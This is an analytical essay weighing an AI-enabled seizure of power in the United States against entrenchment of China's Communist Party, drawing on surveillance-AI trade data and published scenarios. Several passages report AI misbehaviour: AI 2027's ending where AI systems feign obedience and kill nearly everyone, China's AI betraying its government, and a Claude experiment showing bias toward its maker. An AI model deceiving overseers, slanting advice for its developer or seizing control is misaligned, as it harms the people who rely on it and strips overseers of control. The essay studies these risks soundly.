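Election observers can, with very little effort, weaken the pressure that democracies put on autocrats abroad. When Joseph Kabila claimed re-election as president of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2011, local observers called the vote fraudulent, and the United States and the European Union questioned it. Five African organisations then issued a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the vote, and the Western governments softened their criticism. Democratic pressure can therefore weaken even while every powerful democracy remains free.

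### Selling the tools of repression

Chinese companies have become the largest exporters of surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected announcements of cross-border sales from 2008 to 2021. Their main sample covers the 100 largest economies and contains 1,488 deals. Chinese companies made 238 of them, with buyers in 83 countries, and American companies made 211, with buyers in 57.

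| Average number of deals per buying country | 48 mature democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as many systems as weak democracies and autocracies did, presumably because they are richer, so a purchase alone does not mean that a government intends to repress anyone. Chinese companies made only about a quarter of the deals in weak democracies and autocracies, so most of these buyers could probably find another supplier if those companies stopped selling.

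China sells other advanced technology about equally to mature democracies and to weak democracies and autocracies. But after adjusting for buyers' wealth and distance, Beraja and colleagues find that China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its trade in other advanced goods. American sales have no such tilt. Chinese police forces buy these systems and share large amounts of video with the companies that make them, which helps the companies improve their products. Companies that win police contracts also become more likely to export. If an entrenched Chinese Communist Party watched its own people more closely, it would therefore probably have better tools to sell.

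The timing of the purchases suggests that some buyers want the technology to help them control unrest. In years when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, its chance of a deal with a Chinese company rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The chance did not rise beforehand, and it fell back in the following years. Mature democracies did not buy more in years of unrest, and neither group bought more of China's other advanced technology. The measure of unrest is crude, because it comes from news reports and counts sanctions, investigations and official demands along with protests.

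### Buying a tool and becoming more autocratic

It is much harder to show that the tools make countries less free. A ruler who has decided to crush his opponents may buy cameras, arrest journalists and rig the next election in the same year. The cameras and the rigged election would then appear together in the data even if the cameras had not made the country less free.

Beraja and colleagues compared 46 weak democracies and autocracies between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest had a larger decline in the quality of their elections. The difference was 0.5 to 0.7 points on an index whose standard deviation across all countries is about 0.7. The researchers suggest that both the purchases and the decline may result from a regime's move towards tighter control, and they do not claim that the purchases caused the decline.

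Two of their other results support that reading. Governments facing unrest also bought more Chinese weapons, as one would expect if they were buying whatever might help them stay in power. Purchases from the United States in years of unrest were also associated with a decline of similar size, though the estimate is less precise. So if surveillance AI does help entrench regimes, American products may do so too.

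Among the heavier buyers, 1 of 21 regimes later became a consolidated democracy (4.7%), compared with 5 of 23 among the lighter buyers (21.7%). This is the study's most direct evidence about entrenchment, but it rests on the six countries that made this transition. If the purchases had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven almost one time in five.

To separate the effect of the tools from the effect of a government's intentions, researchers would need cases where purchases depended on something unrelated to the government's plans. For example, a supplier might cut its prices only for some countries, or stop exporting to countries where it had been the only seller. Researchers could then compare countries whose rulers were equally keen on repression but had different access to the tools. Beraja and colleagues have good evidence that unrest leads governments to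 buy the tools, but they have no such comparison for what happens afterwards.

Documents leaked from the Chinese company Geedge Networks in 2025 describe a more complete kind of export. Geedge had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar with systems, similar to China's own, that filter and monitor a whole country's internet traffic. Pakistan had previously used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Here too the buyers had a choice of suppliers, and at least one of these governments had restricted the internet before buying from Geedge.

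Language models, which could do the reading that mass surveillance requires, are harder to track than cameras. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned users who were working on a tool to report on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. The tool apparently ran on an open-weight model made by Meta, an American company. A government can download such a model, so sales records like those Beraja and colleagues collected would not include the transfer. It would still need chips to run the model on a national scale, and chips are easier to track and withhold.

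The choice of model may also affect what people in other countries read. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Such answers might improve the party's reputation abroad, but they would help a foreign ruler less than a system that identifies his opponents would.

### How mutual help changes the break-even point

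The earlier calculation compared an American seizure of power with the entrenchment of China alone. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live without free and fair elections, which means about 4.6 billion outside China. The table assumes that mutual help locks in dictatorship for some share of those 4.6 billion, and that it lasts as long as the party's rule in China. It gives the chance of global reach that the American seizure would need to affect more people than China and these other autocracies together.

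| Share of the 4.6 billion locked in | If only China's entrenchment leads to this | If an American seizure leads to it as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| A tenth | 19% | 14% |
| Half | 43% | 19% |
| All | 72% | 33% |

The middle column shows the objection at its strongest. If an entrenched China locked in autocracy for half of the people elsewhere who now live without free elections, the seizure would need a 43% chance of becoming global to be judged worse. That figure is hard to justify, because nobody knows whether an American usurper could rule the world.

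The right-hand column seems closer to the truth. A usurper in Washington could help dictators abroad too, and with better AI than China's. The same column applies if autocrats would entrench their rule over these people whatever happened in Washington or Beijing, because neither event would then cause the harm. The middle column requires that China in particular keeps other regimes in power, but the studies of ties and organisations found no sign of that before 2010. China's later sales of surveillance tools are some reason to think that its importance has grown, but they don't justify a share as large as half.

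### What rivalry leaves open

Autocrats with much in common can still become enemies. The Soviet Union and China, which shared an ideology and a main opponent, signed an alliance in 1950. In 1960 Nikita Khrushchev withdrew more than a thousand Soviet experts from China. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought on a disputed river island, killing dozens, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Three years later Mao received President Richard Nixon in Beijing.

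Smaller groups of autocrats also quarrel. The Gulf monarchies cooperated to save Bahrain's monarchy in 2011, but in 2017 Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain cut off trade and travel with Qatar, a fellow member of the Gulf Cooperation Council, and did not restore them until 2021. North Korea sent soldiers to fight for Russia in 2024, but when Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Russia gave Iran no military help.

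Quarrels between autocracies can leave ordinary people a way out. In 1962, as relations between China and the Soviet Union worsened, about 60,000 people, mostly Kazakhs and Uyghurs, fled from Xinjiang in western China into Soviet territory. They still lived under an autocracy, but they escaped the famine and the party that had caused it. If one ruler had controlled the whole world, they would have had no other country to flee to.

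Cooperation between the same governments or their successors has since made that escape much harder. In 2010 a representative of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation that China calls terrorist, tried to enter Kyrgyzstan and learned that he was on a blacklist. He travelled on to Kazakhstan, where, according to Cottiero and Haggard, officials detained him and told him he could not enter any country in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China and Russia lead. So for exiles, a world of many autocracies can begin to resemble a single autocracy long before one ruler controls it.

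Rulers of different countries also make different mistakes. Mao's famine did not reach the Soviet Union, but a world ruler who made the same mistake would have starved people everywhere. Countries can also adopt policies that work better elsewhere, as China did when it let markets grow after Mao.

But rivalry between autocrats has done little to end their rule. Mao stayed in power until he died, and the Soviet party ruled for another three decades after its experts left China. The United States gained most from the split, because it could work with one communist power against the other. If the United States were a dictatorship too, there would be no powerful democracy to take advantage of such a split. Rivals also go to war, and a nuclear war between them could kill more people than a secure world ruler would need to.

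### If rulers agreed to leave one another alone

The benefits of rivalry depend on rulers being free to exploit one another's weaknesses. The Soviet Union admitted people from Xinjiang partly because it was quarrelling with China. A lasting agreement not to interfere, of the kind Davidson and colleagues mention, would remove that freedom. Each ruler could promise to return exiles, block foreign broadcasts and give no help to another's opponents. Other rulers would then offer little help to anyone trying to escape.

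Many autocratic organisations already have a milder version. Of the 29 that Cottiero and Haggard examined, 18 proclaim non-interference in members' affairs. Members apply this selectively, treating human rights groups as intruders while accepting troops who come to save a ruler. The Warsaw Pact took it to mean non-interference by hostile outsiders, which left the Soviet Union free to invade Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

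Promises between rulers are easy to break today, as Qatar found in 2017. AI systems could enforce them, but the rulers would first have to agree on who builds those systems, and each would worry that they were secretly loyal to another ruler. A ruler whose power was growing would also have a reason to wait, since he might get better terms later. Mutual distrust therefore makes such an agreement less likely, but it would do little to protect the people living under one once it was made.

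The agreement would not cover the whole world while powerful democracies stayed outside it. Exiles could live in those democracies, and officials in the autocracies could see that another kind of government worked. An elected American government might sign something similar to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but its voters and courts could push it to keep sheltering dissidents. A usurper would not face that pressure, and he would have a strong reason to sign, since the agreement would also stop foreign governments from helping Americans remove him.

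## Scenarios and expert judgement

Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, and no regime has yet used AI to make itself impossible to remove, so past coups, conquests and alliances are only a partial guide. Several people who work on AI have also ranked the dangers or written fictional accounts of the coming decades. These opinions and illustrative stories are most useful for showing which assumptions lead someone to expect a ruler of one country and which lead them to expect a ruler of the world.

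### Amodei's order of concern

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country in about 2027 and act ten times as fast as everyone else. They represent the AI that he thinks could arrive within a few years, running as millions of copies in a data centre. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

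Amodei worries about small groups causing destruction, because a terrorist needs little power to release a disease. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so for that danger he worries about those with the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a history of repression. He lists four groups "in order of severity".

| Order | Group | Why he worries | What limits the danger |
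|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | China is second in AI and the likeliest country to overtake the United States, and the party already runs a high-tech surveillance state | A shortage of advanced chips |
| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards against using its army and spies on its own people | Those safeguards, though some are eroding |
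| 3 | Non-democracies with large data centres | Their governments could seize the centres and use the AI in them | They cannot build frontier AI themselves |
| 4 | AI companies | They control models, data centres and expertise, and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users | They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state |

Amodei asks readers not to take anything in the essay as a claim about certainty or even likelihood, but most of his reasons for ranking the threats concern likelihood. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first partly because it has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism, which he thinks may be the default outcome inside China. A clear path makes an outcome more likely but no worse. He is less worried about companies partly because much of what they would have to do to seize power is illegal or at least very suspicious. Severity matters more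 when he ranks other autocracies below China, because a government that cannot advance the AI frontier has less chance of dominating other countries.

His list is best read as a ranking of overall danger, combining likelihood and severity. Someone could accept it and still think a seizure of power in the United States would be worse if it happened. For example, if the party's entrenchment were five times as likely as the seizure, and the seizure three times as harmful, the party would still rank first.

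Other parts of the essay support the idea that the seizure would be worse. Amodei writes that if one country's military controlled the whole "country of geniuses" and nobody else had an equivalent, other countries could no more defend themselves than mice could against humans. This would be true whether a usurper or the party controlled that military. He also calls democracies the immune system that the world needs to fight autocracies, and warns that an immune system can turn on the body. On this analogy, a democracy that turned on its own people would also stop fighting autocracies, which is close to the premise that the world would lose its democratic counterweight.

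He admits that his remedies are in tension. He wants to deny China chips and to arm democracies with AI, and both policies would widen the lead inherited by anyone who seized power in Washington. To limit that risk, he would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee autonomous weapons.

Amodei's route to world rule requires that rivals lack comparable AI and that nuclear weapons stop deterring attack. Winter-Levy doubted the second condition in his exchange with Davidson. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces, or disable the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also use drones against a nuclear power whose leaders were unwilling to start a nuclear war over a drone attack. Or it might rely on surveillance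 and propaganda, so that no single moment seemed to justify a nuclear response. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but offers the possibility as a reason for caution.

If rivals did have comparable AI, Amodei expects a different bad outcome, in which autocratic powers divide the world and each represses its own people. Citizens without powerful AI would find such governments very hard to overthrow. He therefore thinks national entrenchment is terrible even if nobody conquers the world. A reader who agrees has less reason to treat global reach as the deciding issue.

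### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Four months after Amodei's essay, his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China. The paper describes two scenarios that might follow from American decisions on chips and access to models.

In one scenario, Washington enforces its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. By 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China cannot match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. All the leading laboratories are in the United States, and most of the world relies on their products. In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries and sell models that are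 cheap and good enough, and the Chinese Communist Party gains influence over the economies that depend on them.

In the second scenario, the Chinese party has global power because it sells AI models abroad, without occupying any country. Its models don't need to be the best, because its customers care about price and about running the models on their own premises. This influence is weaker than the ability to impose its will on other countries, but it could grow into that if customers had no alternative.

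The first scenario is good only if the United States remains a democracy, which Anthropic assumes. It lists political stability during the economic transition, which it calls "resilience", as one of four fronts of the competition, but leaves it aside. Somebody who seized power in that scenario would control every leading laboratory and have a lead two to four times as long as the roughly six months measured in 2026. Anthropic's preferred future is therefore the one in which an American seizure of power would do the most harm abroad. It is probably also the one in which the Chinese party's entrenchment would do the least.

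Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese companies to sell models, so chip controls would weaken its rivals, action against copying would protect its products, and government support for exporting American AI would enlarge its market. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its 200-million-dollar contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with the data company Palantir.

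Anthropic's commercial interest in export controls is a reason to check its claims, and some of them hold up. It puts Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI's estimates imply the same figure. Independent tests support its statement that American models are at least several months ahead. Its claim that Chinese exports have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent goes further than the evidence that Beraja and colleagues collected. Some supporters of export controls, including Davidson, have no commercial interest in them.

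### From Washington to the world

The fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours involves no noticeable coup. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, some of them Chinese, start doing the same within months. Fearing China's industrial strength, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of nine officials and executives. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

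By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, which would give the combined company control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models produced for the council predict that China will overtake the United States if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. Most citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger are using Apex or Paradox models, and are told that it serves the country. By 2035 the executives could openly seize the council, but they do not need to because their systems draft the proposals and evaluate the options.

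This story extends beyond America because it assumes that the US economy triples while other countries stagnate. 80,000 Hours does not explain why China would stagnate when its laboratories were only months behind. Even on that assumption, American dominance in 2035 would be incomplete, because the United States would produce only about half of the world's output. Davidson thinks a country could begin to outgrow the rest of the world from that share. The executives would have power over other governments then mainly because they would decide which countries receive help from AI.

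Fear of China leads the US government to merge the laboratories and later leads the public to accept the merger of Apex and Paradox. Someone who worries only about China might therefore support the steps that make a seizure of power in the United States easier.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a more direct path to world rule. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, describes the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In the extinction ending, the United States and China race each other, and AI systems that only pretend to obey kill nearly everyone, leaving no human in power. In the other ending, the leading American company slows down just long enough to make its AI obedient, and a small committee of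 officials and executives controls that AI. China's AI betrays the Chinese government, which falls, and a world government forms under American leadership.

That ending is global in scope because AI improves itself to superintelligence within months and because the American system has far more compute than the Chinese one. American elections continue, so the committee gains worldwide power without a formal seizure. The Chinese party fails to entrench itself because its AI was never loyal to it. An autocrat who automates repression has to trust the machines as much as he once had to trust the police, and *AI 2027* illustrates how that trust could be misplaced.

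Luisa Rodriguez, summarizing her earlier interview with Kokotajlo, reports that he calls this ending a "terrifying path" and not something to aim for, although readers sometimes call it the good ending. In 2026 he ranked the concentration of power second among the problems of superintelligence, behind the loss of human control over AI and ahead of a third world war. He thinks power will become concentrated whether companies or the US government win their current struggle over who controls AI.

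Like MacAskill and Hadshar, Kokotajlo thinks that the prospect of one country's dominance could provoke other countries. He imagines Putin wondering whether American AI will soon find a counter to Russia's nuclear weapons. An attempt at global reach could therefore end in nuclear war, which neither premise of the judgement covers.

*AI 2040*, the follow-up from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its plan, the United States and China agree to forbid rapid self-improvement by AI, publish how they train their models, and let companies in other countries catch up. Each could build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a war, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Someone who seized power in Washington would then inherit no lead in AI, and Beijing could destroy much of his newest compute,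 so his rule would probably be confined to one country. The Chinese Communist Party would be just as confined, but it would have access to the best AI and could use it to entrench itself at home. The plan therefore does much more to limit a regime's global reach than to prevent national entrenchment.

### Coups in countries that use AI without building it

All these scenarios begin in a country that builds frontier AI. One argument from 2026 is that AI-enabled coups will come first in countries that use frontier AI but don't build it. Governments, armies and companies there come to depend on American or Chinese models that they can neither do without nor correct. Laws and company rules against abuse protect people in the countries where the AI is built. A foreign government or company that wants minerals, customers or a military ally could therefore help a small local group take power without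 breaking any rule at home.

Even without advanced AI, powerful foreign organisations have offered local groups abilities they lacked. In 1954 the CIA organised the coup that removed President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala, who had expropriated some of the unused land of the United Fruit Company, an American firm that was the country's largest landowner. Historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying mattered compared with Washington's fear of communism. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

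The protections often stop at the border. In its 2026 dispute with the US Department of War over mass surveillance, Anthropic defended a limit that protected Americans. Amodei most firmly opposes domestic surveillance and propaganda, although he would also like an international taboo against the worst abuses. A model that refuses to help plan a coup in Washington might help with one elsewhere if its makers based the refusal on American law.

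Amodei places non-democracies with data centres low on his list because they cannot advance the AI frontier. That limitation matters much less for a coup, since plotters in a small country only need to outmatch their own army and opposition. He also imagines a government seizing a foreign company's data centre, whereas the danger in the 2026 argument is that foreigners use AI to help seize the government.

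A coup of this sort is hard to classify as national or global in scope, because it changes the government of one country but leaves the new ruler dependent on whoever supplies his AI. The supplier could cut off the service, read the information that passes through it, or make the AI loyal to the supplier. A power that installed such rulers in 20 countries of 30 million people each would have 600 million people, nearly twice the population of the United States, under governments that depended on it, without conquering any country. The break-even calculation assumed that a usurper either gains global reach or does not, but reach that grows country by country could stop anywhere in between.

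This possibility both supports and weakens the judgement that an American seizure would be worse. A usurper in Washington would have the best AI to offer foreign plotters and nobody at home to object. But the United States was a democracy when it overthrew Árbenz, so it could help overthrow foreign governments without a seizure at home. An entrenched Chinese party could also gain this ability, and the data centres in Anthropic's second world would give it a head start.

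The method may not spread from weak states to strong ones. A ruler who relies on a foreign AI service could lose it if the supplier changes its mind, and one who runs a downloadable model on his own chips is limited by how many he has. Coups have always been concentrated in countries with weak institutions, so an early success there would be little evidence of how the method would fare against American courts, newspapers and armed forces. It would still give plotters elsewhere a working example, and such examples mattered a good deal in the 1930s.

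### What kind of person would rule

If AI let one person rule for centuries, that person's values could matter more than the number of people he ruled at first. The usual argument against a usurper is that the contest for absolute power rewards manipulation, ruthlessness and sometimes cruelty. 80,000 Hours adds that power would corrupt even a ruler who began with good intentions, because once he was secure he would lose nothing by abandoning other people when their interests became inconvenient.

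AI could change which traits help someone seize power. Someone who took over by controlling a laboratory's models would need to charm or frighten fewer allies than Hitler did, but would need more technical understanding and foresight. 80,000 Hours accepts that a person might even take power reluctantly, to stop rivals from racing to build unsafe AI, though it does not find this argument compelling. It is also unfair to compare a usurper with an ideal ruler, since ordinary people's moral views are far from ideal. These replies apply better to a laboratory's chief executive than to the president in Davidson's story, who rises through conventional politics and punishes people who push back.

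They also fail to compare the usurper with an established autocrat or ruling party, which is the comparison that matters here. Those rulers went through harsh selection too. Stalin and Mao fought their way to the top. Kim Jong Un inherited his position, so he had to do little to win power, although keeping it has involved killing his uncle. Chinese leaders rise through decades of party promotion, which presumably rewards patience and caution along with ruthlessness.

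A usurper is always the founder of his regime, and this does count against him. Caplan found that the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less willing to sacrifice lives for total control. If AI preserved each regime as it was when it became secure, China would be stuck with one of Mao's successors and the United States with a founder. The evidence that successors are milder comes from a handful of communist regimes, and there are exceptions. The Kims have not softened much in three generations, and Xi Jinping has reversed some of the loosening his predecessors allowed.

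An American usurper's rule would also be harder to predict than the party's. The party has a record, including the repression of the Uyghurs, that Amodei counts against it, while the usurper would have no record of running a dictatorship. He might leave most people's daily lives alone or become another Mao, and nobody could remove him once his rule was secure. Someone who mainly fears the worst case should therefore worry more about him than about the party, even if he would probably rule more mildly.

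The second part of the dispute is whether people could still improve their moral views. 80,000 Hours argues that when many people share power, at least some will think hard about what they value, and their disagreements will prompt others to do the same. A few rulers might impose their current values without questioning them. If the Romans or the Victorians had been able to do that, their moral blind spots would have become permanent policy.

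A world with many centres of power also lets people with different values trade. Suppose one person in 100 holds the best moral view, and it requires something the other 99 care little about, such as humane treatment of animals. In a free world, the people who hold that view could get much of what they wanted by offering the others something in return. A world dictator picked at random would have only a 1% chance of holding the view, and if he did not, nobody would be in a position to bargain with him.

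Both arguments depend on how much of the world the regime rules. An entrenched Chinese Communist Party would end open argument for 1.4 billion people, but the other 6.8 billion could continue it, and the party could still trade with them. Much the same would be true of a usurper who ruled only Americans. If either ruled the world, open argument could continue only if the ruler allowed it. A wise ruler might, and could use AI to test his own beliefs, but that is a lot to hope for from someone who had just overthrown a constitution, or from a party that censors discussion of its own past.

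Free countries may lose the benefits of argument even if nobody seizes power. If AI systems become much better than people at persuasion, public debate might reward whoever has the strongest system, and whatever has made moral progress possible so far could stop working. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about an experiment that points in this direction. Researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to advise a person choosing between a job they were passionate about and one that paid more. Claude was more likely to favour the better-paid job, and to find papers that supported it, when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. He said the difference was not huge, but he thought small biases across millions of conversations could have real effects. Anyone who expects debate to decay like this should see less difference between keeping a democracy and losing it.

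The ruler's character may also matter less than that of his AI systems. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez 2025), Kokotajlo describes a world in which a few companies each run millions of copies of their best systems, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. He says nobody yet knows how to choose what those minds value, and he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. A ruler in either Beijing or Washington who replaced his officials with AI would also dismiss the people who could have noticed that it was no longer obeying him.

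### How thin the numbers are

Most of these judgements come without probabilities. Caplan's 5% estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government predates modern AI. Kokotajlo's team gives a 5% to 20% chance that something like its plan for a slowdown will happen, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even then. None of these figures is the probability that somebody will seize power in a democracy or that an autocracy will entrench itself.

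Other forecasts concern steps along the way. 80,000 Hours reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. It also cites a survey in which the typical AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI. Such answers are fragile. In the same survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but its date for even odds of full automation of human labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions are nearly the same.

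Even so, the 20% helps estimate how plausible global reach is. Suppose a usurper can dominate the world only after explosive progress, and then has an even chance of keeping the American lead and an even chance that nobody stops him. His chance of dominating the world is then 20% × 50% × 50%, or 5%, well below the 13% threshold in the starting case of the break-even calculation.

But explosive AI progress would make both a coup and global domination easier. If it makes a coup three times as likely, the chance that a given coup happens during explosive progress rises from 20% to 43%, and the coup leader's chance of dominating the world rises to 11%. If it makes a coup ten times as likely, the leader's chance rises to 18%. Whether the seizure passes the threshold therefore depends on how much explosive progress raises the odds of a coup, which the survey did not cover.
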